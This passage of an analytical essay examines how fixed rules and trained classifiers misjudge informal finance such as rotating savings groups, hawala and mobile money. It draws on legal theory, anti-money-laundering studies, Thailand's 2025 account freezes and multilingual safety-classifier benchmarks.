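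By 1991 Schauer considered such arguments often overstated, and put more weight on the risk of mistakes. An official who may depart from a rule when it gives a bad result will also depart from it when it gives a good one. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 5 cases out of 100. Reviewers with discretion correct 4 of those, but wrongly make exceptions in 10 of the other 95. They end up with 11 errors instead of 5, so the company would do better to keep the rule. If the reviewers made fewer than 4 wrong exceptions, it would do better to give them discretion.

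Schauer's other argument is about who has the power to revise a rule. A police officer may be convinced that tapping a phone without a court order would do more good than harm, and may even be right. Schauer was still reluctant to let the officer revise the rule, because that decision belongs to somebody else. A payment company has similar reasons for limiting its reviewers' discretion. A reviewer who can exempt any customer who seems honest may exempt the ones who resemble her, and fraudsters would soon learn how to seem honest.

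Rules needn't be absolute to have these benefits. Schauer suggested that an official might follow a rule unless there is a very strong reason not to. The park keeper could admit the memorial truck, since excluding it would be preposterous, and still turn away a quiet electric golf cart that would do no harm either. Schauer admitted he didn't know how often officials can briefly consider a rule's purpose without reconsidering the whole case.

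This defence only partly applies to classifiers. They do restrain individual reviewers, and a fixed classifier usually treats identical records alike. But people can't predict how a rule will apply unless they know what its category covers. A trained classifier's category is whatever scores above a threshold, so the treasurer of a savings group can't find out whether eleven deposits would pass where twelve would not. She is subject to a rigid rule that she can't plan around. The company has a reason not to tell her where the limit is, because fraudsters would use that information to avoid detection.

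### How the treasurer becomes a violator

Suppose a payment company builds a classifier after two incidents. In one, a man collected deposits from strangers and disappeared. In the other, an account holder forwarded stolen money for a gang. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small text classifier for chatbots in enough detail to show some of the choices the company would face, as made in a real system.

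The company's staff first need a harm category, and they file both incidents under "illicit collection of funds". The payers and the organiser didn't know and trust one another in either case. Nobody writes this down because it doesn't help to tell the two incidents apart, even though it distinguishes the fraud from the savings group. Leaving it out is probably the most important loss in the whole process, and it happens before anyone has written a rule.

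Someone then drafts the policy: "Customers may not collect money from several people and pay it out to others without a licence." The drafter has chosen conditions that an employee can check. A licence is a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for what matters, which here is whether anyone can hold the organiser to account. A regulator can hold a licensed firm to account, and the neighbours can do the same with the treasurer, whom they see every day, but only a licence satisfies the policy. The policy also leaves out the reason for the ban, so a later reader can't tell that it was meant to prevent deception.

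Labellers ask how many people count as "several". The labelling guide defines this as five or more senders in a week, with at least 80 percent of the money leaving the account within two days. The labellers now agree with one another much more often. One of them, whose mother ran a savings group for years, immediately recognises the pattern as a savings group. The only options on her form are "violation" and "no violation", and under the guide she has to choose "violation". Her label looks the same in the data as one from a colleague who had no doubts, so what she knew about the practice is not recorded.

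The training examples come from accounts that the company has already investigated. Savings groups that ran smoothly gave nobody a reason to complain, so few of them are in the data, and labellers marked those few as violations. The labels record whether a labeller thought the guide applied, not whether anyone lost money, so the model can't learn from outcomes. The labeller may also be a language model. Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to assign harm categories to the unsafe examples in their training data, and described those labels as a weak form of supervision.

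The model learns obvious features from these labels, such as equal deposits and a quick payout, but it may also learn features that nobody intended. Savings groups have local names, such as "susu" in parts of West Africa and the Caribbean and "tanda" in Mexico, and members may type them in the payment note. If the only tandas in the training data were shams that investigators had caught, the model will treat the word as evidence of fraud, because it cannot distinguish a feature that causes harm from one that merely occurs alongside it.

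The classifier gives the treasurer's account a score of 0.74, and the company's threshold is 0.70. The account is therefore flagged just like one that scored 0.99, and the flag doesn't show the model's uncertainty. In GLiGuard, the rules for combining outputs can matter more than the threshold. The system scores a text against 14 harm categories and accepts any that reaches 0.5. If no label reaches 0.5, it takes the highest-scoring one, and any label other than "benign" changes a safe verdict on a user's prompt to unsafe. Under the published procedure, a harm category with a score of 0.30 could therefore make a prompt unsafe if "benign" scored 0.29 and everything else scored less. The GLiGuard paper points out that the override on prompts can only add to the harmful cases caught. For the same reason, it can only add to the false positives.

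Finally, the guardrail holds 240 dollars and notifies the treasurer that she has broken the policy on illicit collection of funds. The notice omits the score of 0.74 and the labeller's doubts. If she appeals, the reviewer compares her account with the policy sentence and finds that it matches. The company may then add her case to the training data as a confirmed violation.

The drafter wanted conditions that staff could check, and the guide's author wanted labellers to agree. Each choice was reasonable for the job that person was doing, much as the printers' software in the workplace studies was reasonable to the people paying for the printing.

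### A fact that is not in the record

Whether a larger model could clear the treasurer depends on its input. If two accounts have exactly the same record, any classifier that uses only the record, from a two-line rule to the most capable model, must treat them the same way or choose between them at random.

If all 1,000 accounts in the earlier example, 600 savings groups and 400 frauds, have the same record, a classifier that flags them all produces 600 false positives, and one that flags none misses 400 frauds. The best possible model would report a 40 percent chance of fraud for each account, which is accurate but doesn't help separate the savings groups from the frauds. In general, if a fraction *q* of the cases with a given record are harmful, and *M* and *F* are again the losses from a miss and a false flag, the average loss per case can't fall below the smaller of *q* × *M* and (1 −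 *q*) × *F*. More training data brings a model closer to this minimum but can't take it below.

An additional fact can reduce the minimum number of errors, even if it is unreliable. Suppose the company asks each organiser whether the payers know one another. Of the 600 savings groups, 95 percent answer yes, and half of the 400 fraudsters lie and answer yes too. That gives 770 accounts that answered yes, of which 200 are frauds, and 230 that answered no, of which 200 are frauds. If the company flags only those that answered no, it makes 30 false positives and misses 200 frauds, for a total of 230 errors. Without the question, the best policy made 400 errors, and no improvement in the model could reduce that number.

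A model can sometimes infer the missing fact from proxies. People who live on the same street often know one another, so shared postcodes might count in a group's favour. This improves accuracy on average, but it fails a group whose members have moved to different cities and kept up their payments. It also helps a fraudster who recruits victims street by street. A proxy shifts errors onto the people it fits poorly, who may well be those the company knows least about.

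### Errors that better models do remove

The treasurer's account shows that the payers take turns receiving the money until everybody has received exactly what they put in. In a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, some people receive more than they paid and others lose what they put in. A classifier can detect this difference from the full payment history, but not from weekly totals alone. A language model trained on text about savings groups might recognise the pattern even if no labeller had ever marked an example.

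Stronger models can also correct for careless labels, understand a payment note in an unfamiliar spelling, or tell a question about fraud from an attempt to commit it. In these cases, the record contained the evidence but a weaker model failed to use it. To check whether an error is of this kind or comes from missing evidence, a developer could give the same record, and nothing else, to people who know the practice well. If they can identify the savings group, a better model might learn to do so, but if they need to ask who the payers are, the record doesn't contain enough information.

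The full history also has limits. A dishonest treasurer might run eight perfect rounds and then disappear with the ninth week's money, and until then her record would be identical to an honest treasurer's. Her neighbours can't be certain about her either, but they have known her for years and could try to find her through her sister, whose address they know.

### One rule, five readers

Classifiers that read the policy at run time skip the labelling and training steps, which removes several of the losses and makes the result depend on how a model interprets the wording. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much models differ in their interpretations. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, and asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether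 chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it isn't obvious how a reply about something like a spreadsheet formula would do that.

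These numbers sound worse than they are, because a single dissenter among five models breaks a consensus. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 percent of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of all cases. For that to happen in 85 percent of cases, each would have to depart about 32 percent of the time, which is a lot for a yes-or-no question. The rules are also unusually vague, and the models are from 2024 and 2025, so the study is a poor guide to how often today's models would disagree about a payment policy.

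The five models tended to read rules broadly, but they didn't do so with every rule. Most of them read a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly, and a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity broadly. If this carries over to other policies, models could apply a company's prohibitions too broadly and its protections for local customs too narrowly, without anyone having decided that they should.

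He and colleagues then tried two ways to bring the readings together. They measured disagreement as entropy, which for a set of yes-or-no verdicts is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of verdicts that are "yes". It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72.

One method was to tell the models how to interpret the rules. The researchers tested 12 instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. They adapted these instructions from principles judges use to read statutes, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the words or giving weight to the purpose. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many instructions reduced it for a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's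 benefit.

The other method was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new versions, and the researchers kept those that produced the least disagreement. This time they gave one model each of the 12 instructions in turn and treated the results as 12 readers, instead of comparing five models. A rule that told the chatbot to "minimize overall threats to humanity" started with an average entropy of 0.413, about what would result if one of the 12 readers dissented in every conversation. The revised rule, to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity, scored 0.033, equivalent to one dissenter in about every twelfth conversation. Three of the four other rewritten rules improved by similarly large amounts. The fourth, about privacy and property, improved less, from 0.345 to 0.096.

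Some of this agreement may come from changing what the rule requires. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revision only forbade promoting or condoning them. A reply about growing tomatoes does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader would fail it under the original wording, but everyone can pass it under the revision, which is probably more sensible for a chatbot. The researchers had seven people check the revisions and selected versions that a majority did not think had substantially changed the meaning. They also acknowledged that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended.

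That last limitation matters most for the savings group. If the company replaced "several people" with "five or more people" and defined every other term in its policy, all 12 readers might agree to flag the treasurer, which would bring the entropy to zero. Rewriting narrows Hart's penumbra but doesn't reduce Schauer's over-inclusion. Disagreement between models can also be useful to a developer because it may point to a case the drafter never considered, and a rewrite that aims only at agreement removes that warning.

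### Are some norms beyond any classifier?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that some tasks are difficult in ways that bigger models and more data won't fix. One of the five sources of this difficulty is "normative open texture", where a norm "does not determine its own application in novel cases". For example, a bank may have to decide whether its new lending product complies with a law against "unjustified disparate impact" on protected groups, when the law doesn't define "unjustified". Software can calculate dozens of fairness measures, but in Li's view it can't settle which of them the law requires. Li puts anti-money-laundering checks in the same class of task.

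The part of Li's argument that relies on Wittgenstein is weak. Li quotes the paradox from section 201 but omits the sentences in which Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding. Taken at face value, the paradox would apply to adding 2 as much as to judging fairness, so it couldn't pick out a special group of tasks that resist automation. Hart's argument supports Li better because it concerns particular words and doubtful cases, but it supports a narrower conclusion, since most applications of most rules fall within the core of settled meaning.

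Li borrows a more useful distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, between uncertainty, where people lack information, and equivocality, where they have the same information but disagree about what it means. Li argues that AI can help with uncertainty, but that only people negotiating with one another can resolve equivocality.

By this test, most of the savings group's trouble is uncertainty. If the company knew that the payers know one another and take turns, few people would call the arrangement a fraud. Some equivocality would remain. One member may keep making payments she can no longer afford only because she would be ashamed to stop. The other members may call that commitment, and a consumer-protection official may call it pressure. More data about her account won't settle which of them is right. So the distinction works well for parts of a case, but Li's label for all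 anti-money-laundering work is too coarse.

People can also settle over time how a norm applies. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes a theory by the philosopher John Horty in which past decisions rank the reasons for and against applying a rule. Suppose a court decides that a moped counts as a vehicle under a ban on vehicles in the park, because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A motor scooter has the same two features, so the ranking requires the same answer. A child's tricycle has only the recreational feature, so the ranking forbids calling it a vehicle. With enough decisions of this kind, fewer cases remain in doubt, and a machine could apply the ranking as well as a person could.

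Horty's theory allows for Li's claim in cases that raise a new reason. If the next arrival at the park is an ambulance, the earlier decisions don't settle the case, because no court has weighed an emergency against the danger to pedestrians. The court may decide either way, and its choice will bind later courts. Likewise, when a company's reviewers see their first savings group, somebody has to decide whether trust among neighbours counts as a reason at all, and how it ranks against the lack of a licence. Li offers no experiment to show that an AI system would decide this badly, and a current model could probably write a respectable argument for either side. Schauer's point about the police officer is the stronger objection to leaving the choice to the model. The officer might have been right about the phone tap and still lacked the authority to order it.

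## What happens when automated checks meet informal finance and trade?

Banks applied automated rules to their customers' payments long before language models existed, so payment monitoring has the longest record of how such rules affect people who trade informally. The public record is patchy because banks keep their data confidential, and the most useful figures come from a banking lobby group and a simulation. More direct evidence came from Thailand in 2025, when a campaign against online fraud froze market traders' bank accounts.

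### From an alert to a report

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards for fighting it. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) write in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that these standards require banks to know who their clients are and how risky they are, and to monitor and report suspicious behaviour.

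Traditionally, banks monitor payments with fixed if-then rules written by experts. When a payment meets a rule's condition, the software raises an alert, or flag. A bank officer then dismisses the alert or reports it to the national financial intelligence unit. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) described replacing these rules with machine learning as still more an aspiration than a reality.

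An alert therefore doesn't block a customer by itself. The savings group's treasurer could trigger one every week without losing any money, as long as an officer dismissed each one. But banks are not allowed to disclose information about alerts, so the treasurer can't respond to a suspicion she doesn't know about. Banks also get little feedback on the reports they file, so an officer who reports a savings group by mistake may never learn of the error.

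### Patterns that honest people also produce

The simplest rules concern amounts. Banks in the United States must report every cash transaction over 10,000 dollars, whether or not it looks suspicious. Some launderers respond by splitting a large sum into smaller ones, a practice investigators call structuring or smurfing. Banks therefore also look for repeated payments just below a limit. A shopkeeper who deposits 9,000 dollars in takings every Friday produces the same pattern.

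Other rules count payments per hour or per day because launderers move money in bursts, but people who sell at weekly markets do too. A rule that flags accounts paid into by many people can catch a fraudster collecting from victims or a family collecting for a funeral. Rules about fast withdrawal target people who pass on stolen money before the bank can recover it, but they also flag a labourer who receives his wages by phone and withdraws them the same afternoon because his landlord accepts only cash.

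Mobile-money agents match several of these patterns at once. Mobile money is electronic money held on a phone without a bank account, and agents, typically small shopkeepers, exchange it for cash. People made about 108 billion mobile-money transactions in 2024, 80 billion of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *What are AML/CFT risks of mobile money services*, a briefing from the anti-corruption research centre U4. An agent takes in and pays out other people's money all day, in small amounts and at irregular intervals. Some agents also make transfers over the counter for customers who have no account, so the record may not show whose money it was. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, note that agents' cash conversion can mimic structuring within a single hour. They list it among the laundering patterns to watch for, which shows how hard it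 is to distinguish laundering from an agent's ordinary work.

In a rotating savings group, many people pay in and the money is quickly paid out. Nahimana and Gaba don't discuss savings groups, but they describe a similar laundering pattern, in which many small transfers converge on a merchant's or business's wallet. A shop has a reason on file for receiving money from strangers, but a savings group's treasurer uses a personal account, so the same traffic probably looks odder there.

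Hawala is a way of sending money through brokers who trust one another. A driver in Dubai gives 1,000 dirhams for his mother in Peshawar to a broker, who phones a partner there to pay her in rupees. No money needs to cross the border at that point. The brokers keep a running account and settle it later with a bank payment, a shipment of goods or transfers in the other direction. A bank sees deposits from many unrelated people and an occasional large payment to a trading company that none of them has heard of. Only the brokers' own ledgers connect the driver to his mother, which is a serious problem for an investigator even if every transfer is honest. Some countries license hawala brokers and others ban them, so the same bank records can come from a lawful business or an illegal one.

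Shared phones and accounts break the assumption that one account belongs to one person. U4 cites a survey in which a third of mobile-money account holders in sub-Saharan Africa relied on a relative or an agent to use their account. *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (2023), based on 72 interviews in Kenya and Tanzania, found that users and agents invent workarounds that change who the user is, who the agent is, or the transaction itself. It also found that these workarounds create new risks for users.

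The Central Bank of the UAE's *Indicative Risk Factors Associated with Transactions* treats a shared address, telephone or e-mail among customers as a warning sign, but only where sharing "is not normal or reasonably justifiable". An officer who knows the neighbourhood could apply this sensible exception, but software with only the account records could not.

### How many alerts are false?

Two figures for false positives are widely repeated. Nahimana and Gaba write that the false-positive rates of rule-based systems in production often exceed 90 to 95 percent, citing a 2021 FATF report on new technologies. Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98 percent of alerts "can be" false positives, citing a 2019 article by the consulting firm McKinsey. Neither pair of researchers measured the figure they give or explains how many banks it covers, so both figures are better evidence of what specialists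 believe than of banks' actual false-positive rates.

Both figures describe the share of alerts that are wrong. The share of harmless payments that a system flags can be far smaller because of the base-rate effect.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports counts from 19 members of the institute, which represents large American banks. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 reports for every 100 alerts. This suggests that officers dismissed about 96 percent of alerts, which seems to support the usual figures. The true share may be lower, because one report can cover several alerts.

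An officer who dismisses an alert may also have missed a real crime, and a report doesn't prove that anyone laundered money. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4 percent of reports. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the US Senate on the banks' behalf, similarly puts follow-up at fewer than 10 percent of cases. If the 4 percent held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 would have led to an inquiry. However, police can use a report without contacting the bank, and banks that want lighter rules have an interest in making the reports look useless.

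Most alerts at large American banks in 2017 seem to have ended in dismissal. The 96 percent figure shouldn't be applied to a mobile-money company in Kigali, and it doesn't show that informal traders received most of the false alerts. At the banks that recorded the type of alert, the survey found that 18 percent concerned structuring, but it did not cover how many of the customers involved were shopkeepers.

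### Nine and a half million invented payments

Nahimana and Gaba wanted a monitoring system that Rwandan investigators could keep up with. They designed it around Rwanda's laws and institutions but tested it only on simulated transactions. The public dataset they used, SAML-D, contains 9,504,852 transactions, about 0.1 percent of which are labelled as one of 17 types of laundering.

They split the data by time, training the model on the earliest 6.65 million transactions, tuning it and choosing its threshold on the next 1.43 million, and testing it on the latest 1.43 million. A random split would have trained the model on payments made after the ones it was tested on. For the same reason, they calculated every feature only from an account's earlier transactions.

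The features describe how an account behaves over an hour, a day or a week. They include the number and total of payments, how fast money moves, the balance between money in and money out, and the variety of people on the other side. Two of the formulas show how the treasurer might look to such a system. The concentration of an account's counterparties is

*H* = Σ *p*(*c*)²,

where *p*(*c*) is the share belonging to counterparty *c*. If one person makes every payment, *H* is 1. With twelve members who pay equal shares, it is 12 × (1/12)², or about 0.08, which is the kind of dispersion that the designers wanted to detect. Burstiness is

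*B* = (*σ* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *μ*),

where *μ* is the average gap between transactions and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps. Clockwork payments give −1, and payments in tight clusters approach 1. If the group makes its twelve payments and one payout at five-minute intervals every Friday evening, *B* is about 0.55. Her money in and money out also cancel exactly, which the paper treats as a possible sign of a pass-through account. None of this tells us what score she would get, because that depends on what the simulated launderers and shopkeepers look like.

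The main model was LightGBM, a program that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Nahimana and Gaba set its threshold so that at least 90 percent of its alerts on the tuning data were correct. In the test period it raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of about 0.89. For comparison, they ran a simple rule that flagged unusually large payments and all payments between banks in different countries. The rule raised 152,464 alerts, of which 525 were correct.

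The test period contained about 1,697 laundering transactions. The model caught 64 of them, or 3.8 percent. The simple rule caught 31 percent but also raised 151,939 false alerts.

Most of the drop from 152,000 alerts to 72 comes from the higher threshold rather than from machine learning. The paper also reports that if analysts review the 5 percent of transactions with the highest scores, they catch 34.2 percent of the laundering, or about 580 cases in about 71,000 transactions. The model therefore detects roughly as much laundering as the rule with fewer than half as many alerts. This is an improvement, but it still means about 120 alerts for each case caught. The rule is also a weak baseline, since every migrant who sends money home from a foreign bank would trigger it.

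Staffing was the main reason for the strict threshold. Nahimana and Gaba assumed 5 million transactions a day and 20 minutes to review each alert. Reviewing the model's alerts would then take about 14 analysts, while the rule would produce 533,000 alerts a day, too many for any team to review. Customers benefit from the limit on alerts, but they could lose that benefit if AI made alerts much easier to review.

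About 63 percent of the laundering transactions the model missed were in the middle range, between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units. Nahimana and Gaba link these to agents' cash conversion and payments converging on merchants, which blend into ordinary retail trade. At this threshold, the model would probably leave most honest agents unflagged, along with most launderers who operate like them. The paper also says that the model catches high-value laundering reliably, but its figures are inconsistent with this. The model missed 51 laundering transactions of 50,000 units or more and caught only 64 of any size, so it caught at most 64 of 115 large ones, or 56 percent.

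Nahimana and Gaba also tried programs that look for unusual transactions without being told which ones are criminal. When these programs were set to raise about one alert per 10,000 transactions, 27 percent of alerts from the best one were correct, compared with less than 1 percent from another, Isolation Forest. Even in a simulation, most payments flagged as unusual were innocent. Combining all the models gave 59 correct alerts and 6 false ones, about the same as LightGBM alone.

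The study can't show how real traders would fare. The simulated data has no agent identities, levels of identity checking or realistic division between town and countryside, so Nahimana and Gaba couldn't compare error rates between groups, a gap they acknowledge as real. Nobody can tell whether the 8 false alerts would have fallen on savings groups or on property developers. They also trained the model only once, on data covering about ten simulated months. They advise that in a real deployment, scores should support an investigation and never restrict an account automatically.

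### Thailand froze first

Online scammers were moving victims' money through "mule accounts", which belong to people who lend or sell them. A few hours' delay could put the money out of reach, so Thailand's authorities had a strong reason to act before investigating. According to The Pattaya News' *Thais fear bank account freezes amid crackdown on mule accounts survey finds* (2025), authorities had frozen more than three million such accounts by mid-September 2025. Suspensions peaked at around 14,000 in one week of August.

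The central bank explained in The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025) that the freezes affected accounts that had received transfers from mule accounts, because police and banks had widened their tracing. A fruit seller could therefore have an account frozen because one customer paid for a durian from a mule account. The freeze was meant to save the victim's money, which might require holding the price of the durian but not the rest of the seller's savings.

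Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that the crackdown had caught thousands of innocent people, including shop owners and street vendors. A vendor told The Phuket News that 70 to 80 percent of daily sales came through bank transfers, and that an account freeze would make it impossible to buy stock. The Bangkok Post quoted a restaurant expert as saying that larger restaurants often buy on credit and have several accounts, while a street-food seller may have one account and live on each day's takings. A mistaken freeze therefore does more harm to the smaller business.

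The authorities responded by reducing the harm from each mistaken freeze. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reported that banks would hold only the suspect amount and release innocent people's money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. Suppose a vendor with 20,000 baht in the bank receives a tainted payment of 200 baht. Freezing the whole account for seven days ties up 140,000 "baht-days". Holding only the 200 baht for one day ties up 200 baht-days, or 1/700 as much, so the harm falls even if the number of false positives stays the same. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) describes the faster releases as an attempt to restore merchants' confidence in digital payments.

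Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank attributed that month's unusual withdrawals to worry about the freezes, and said that many merchants had begun to accept more cash. The freezes were meant to help police trace money, but they pushed some of it into cash that police couldn't trace.

### Listings and messages

Payment companies and online platforms can impose similar holds without any police campaign. *Closing the AI equity gap* (Massally and Louie, 2024), an article for the UN Development Programme, describes how a company might class a region or type of transaction as high risk and hold the money, leaving an employer unable to pay staff or a tenant unable to pay rent.

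Massally and Louie's other examples are about whether customers can find a business. A business may wait a long time to appear on Google Maps because Google's staff can't easily authenticate addresses in some countries or read documents in some local languages. A keyword filter may block a vendor's listing on an online marketplace, and the vendor may be able to appeal only in English. Massally and Louie present these as scenarios that users might encounter, and explain how the harm happens without saying how often. The map delay also isn't strictly a classifier error, because it happens when the person checking the business lacks the knowledge to do it quickly.

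For *'DAIEM'*, Rahman, Haque and Sultana (2025) interviewed 37 people involved in informal online selling in Bangladesh, mostly through Facebook and WhatsApp. Many sellers avoided formal marketplaces because they could sell informally without registering and keep the whole price. Formal marketplaces took a commission, which seven participants called a heavy burden. Buyers judged sellers by talking to them in real time, and twelve said they preferred to return to sellers they trusted. Some asked for a video of the actual item before paying. These are reasonable ways to check a stranger's honesty, but they produce no licence or certificate for a platform to inspect.

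In the interviews, sellers reported that Facebook sometimes blocked or delayed their replies when traffic was high, while buyers could still write to them. Thirteen said they missed customers' comments because no notification arrived. One seller said these failures made her page look unprofessional, when buyers already feared scams. The interviews do not include a count of blocked listings.

Some sellers also changed how they posted to try to rank higher on Facebook. They left prices out of their posts so that people would have to ask for them, got friends to comment, and wrote captions such as "offer ends today". One seller deleted her reply to a customer and posted it again half an hour later to keep the post active. Fraudsters and spammers do these things too, so a classifier trained to spot scams could plausibly penalise behaviour that the ranking system rewards. Rahman and colleagues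 didn't test this, but a platform could do so with its own data.

### Banks that leave altogether

A bank can prevent false alerts by turning away the customers who trigger them. Remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings home, need bank accounts to operate. The UN Capital Development Fund's *AML CFT Guidelines for RSPs* (2025) says that unclear regulatory expectations sometimes lead big banks to avoid smaller firms and customers they see as high risk. Baer told the Senate that banks were leaving regions and types of business that regulators had classed as high risk, because compliance cost too much and mistakes brought severe penalties.

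A bank can lose money by serving an honest firm. If a small remittance company brings in 50,000 dollars a year in fees and reviewing its alerts costs 60,000, the bank loses money even if every alert is false and no regulator complains. The possibility of a fine gives the bank another reason to drop the company. El Harras and Salahddine mention the 2 billion dollars that Danske Bank had to pay over failures at its Estonian branch. Dropping the company harms the migrants who used it, but the bank doesn't pay for that harm.

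Closing a remittance firm's account also reduces a bank's false positives, because the firm's customers no longer generate alerts there. Anyone who judged the bank by its alerts would conclude that it had started treating informal customers better. The "high risk" category can be broad. The Bank Policy Institute's members had about 2.36 million such customers in 2017, and a median of roughly 6 percent of them were the subject of a suspicious activity report. Neither source counts the remittance firms that lost their accounts, so the evidence is stronger on whether and why banks close these accounts than on how many they close.

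### The case for strict checks

Regulators have reason to worry about money laundering, which a UN estimate cited by Jensen and Iosifidis puts at between 2.1 and 4 percent of the world economy. The *MTA Typology* (2019) from Guyana's Financial Intelligence Unit found that structuring seemed to be the preferred way to launder money through money-transfer agents. Launderers could send runners to several agents, none of whom could see a customer's activity elsewhere, and the companies mostly discovered the pattern afterwards. Local knowledge can clear a savings group of suspicion, but even an agent who knew every customer by name would have missed a scheme split among several agents.

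Strict rules also protect the people who use informal finance. Victims of Thai scams needed the money stopped quickly, and members of a savings group would want the same if their treasurer ran off with their savings. Schauer's argument about discretion would suggest that if a bank exempted every customer who claimed to run a savings group, many people would soon make that claim falsely.

The evidence on laundering through mobile money is less clear. U4 notes that there have been few well-documented cases and that most analyses of the risk are hypothetical. Such laundering may be rare, or investigators may seldom find it. U4 also reports a comparison that rated mobile money less risky than cash on anonymity, traceability and oversight, and riskier only because it moves faster. That weakens the case for any check that sends people back to cash. U4 therefore favours controls that vary with the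 product and the user, such as lighter identity checks for accounts with low limits.

In February 2025, FATF replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its standards and defined a proportionate measure as one that matches the level of risk and effectively reduces it (FATF, 2025). Countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower, whereas before they had more freedom to omit them. Supervisors must consider what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, so that they don't push it into overcompliance. Dealing with a customer remotely now counts as a possible sign of higher risk only if the bank has taken no suitable precautions. FATF later issued new guidance on bringing more people into the formal financial system.

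These changes could help a bank justify keeping a small remittance firm as a customer, because a supervisor now has to consider whether the bank is doing too much as well as too little. They help the treasurer less, because FATF sets standards that countries have to turn into law, and no clause explains how a bank's software should recognize twelve equal payments on a Friday as a savings group. A bank that lowers its checks can still be fined if it makes a mistake, while the harm from keeping them strict falls on the treasurer.

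## Do safety classifiers err more on unfamiliar languages and customs?

Researchers can test language-model classifiers without a bank's confidential records, often by giving the classifiers the same prompts in several languages. Classifiers usually do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. Some flag more harmless text, others miss more harmful text, and a few do both. There is less evidence about unfamiliar customs, and hardly any of it concerns practices like savings groups.

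### Few tests count false positives

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) from 2019 to 2026. Seven did not assess false positives, and only five measured them systematically. The other fifteen acknowledged the problem or addressed it only briefly. A developer who compares classifiers on these benchmarks can see how much harm each one catches, but often not how much harmless text it blocks.

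Mustafa and Wu's scores indicate that seven of the 27 benchmarks rely mainly on text from native speakers, and that five of those seven did not assess false positives. They include AfriHate, which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, and BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items. So the benchmarks most likely to contain a local practice seldom show whether classifiers wrongly block it. These counts are approximate, because when Mustafa and Wu both scored the same 12 works, their scores matched only 51 percent of the time.

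### Blocked for being hard to predict

The highest false-positive rates in the review come from CSRT, a 2025 benchmark by Yoo, Yang and Lee. They tested a filter meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks contain strings of characters that people wouldn't normally write, so the filter blocks text that a language model predicts poorly. Mustafa and Wu report that it blocked 87.1 percent of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9 percent of harmless queries that mixed languages.

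The filter measures perplexity, which is

*PPL* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. If every token had a probability of 1/500, it would be 500. Suppose a developer looks at ordinary English text and sets the limit at 200. A model that has read little Bengali gives low probabilities to ordinary Bengali words, so a question about the weather could exceed the limit. A sentence that switches from Bengali to English halfway through is harder still to predict, because the model has seen few such switches.

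The filter doesn't analyse what the text means, so its error rates don't apply to classifiers trained to recognise harm. On RTP-LX, another benchmark in the review, the classifier Llama Guard produced almost no false positives, while Gemma 2B, a small general-purpose model, labelled up to 40 percent of harmless texts as toxic.

### More errors, in both directions

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For the general part of the benchmark, they machine-translated 600 prompts from existing English tests and had fluent speakers correct the translations. They published error rates for 22 systems, including dedicated classifiers, commercial moderation services and general language models instructed to act as classifiers.

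Burmese was one of the hardest languages. F1, a score that drops when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text, was lower in Burmese than in English for 21 of the 22 systems. But the false-positive rate was higher in Burmese for 10 systems and lower for 12.

Gemma 3 27B, a general model from Google, flagged 44 percent of the harmless prompts in English and 71 percent in Burmese. Its F1 scores imply that it caught about 97 percent of the harmful ones in both languages. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the Burmese prompts, harmless or harmful, so its lack of false positives in Burmese doesn't show that it worked well there. In English, it flagged 5 percent of the harmless prompts and slightly more than half of the harmful ones.

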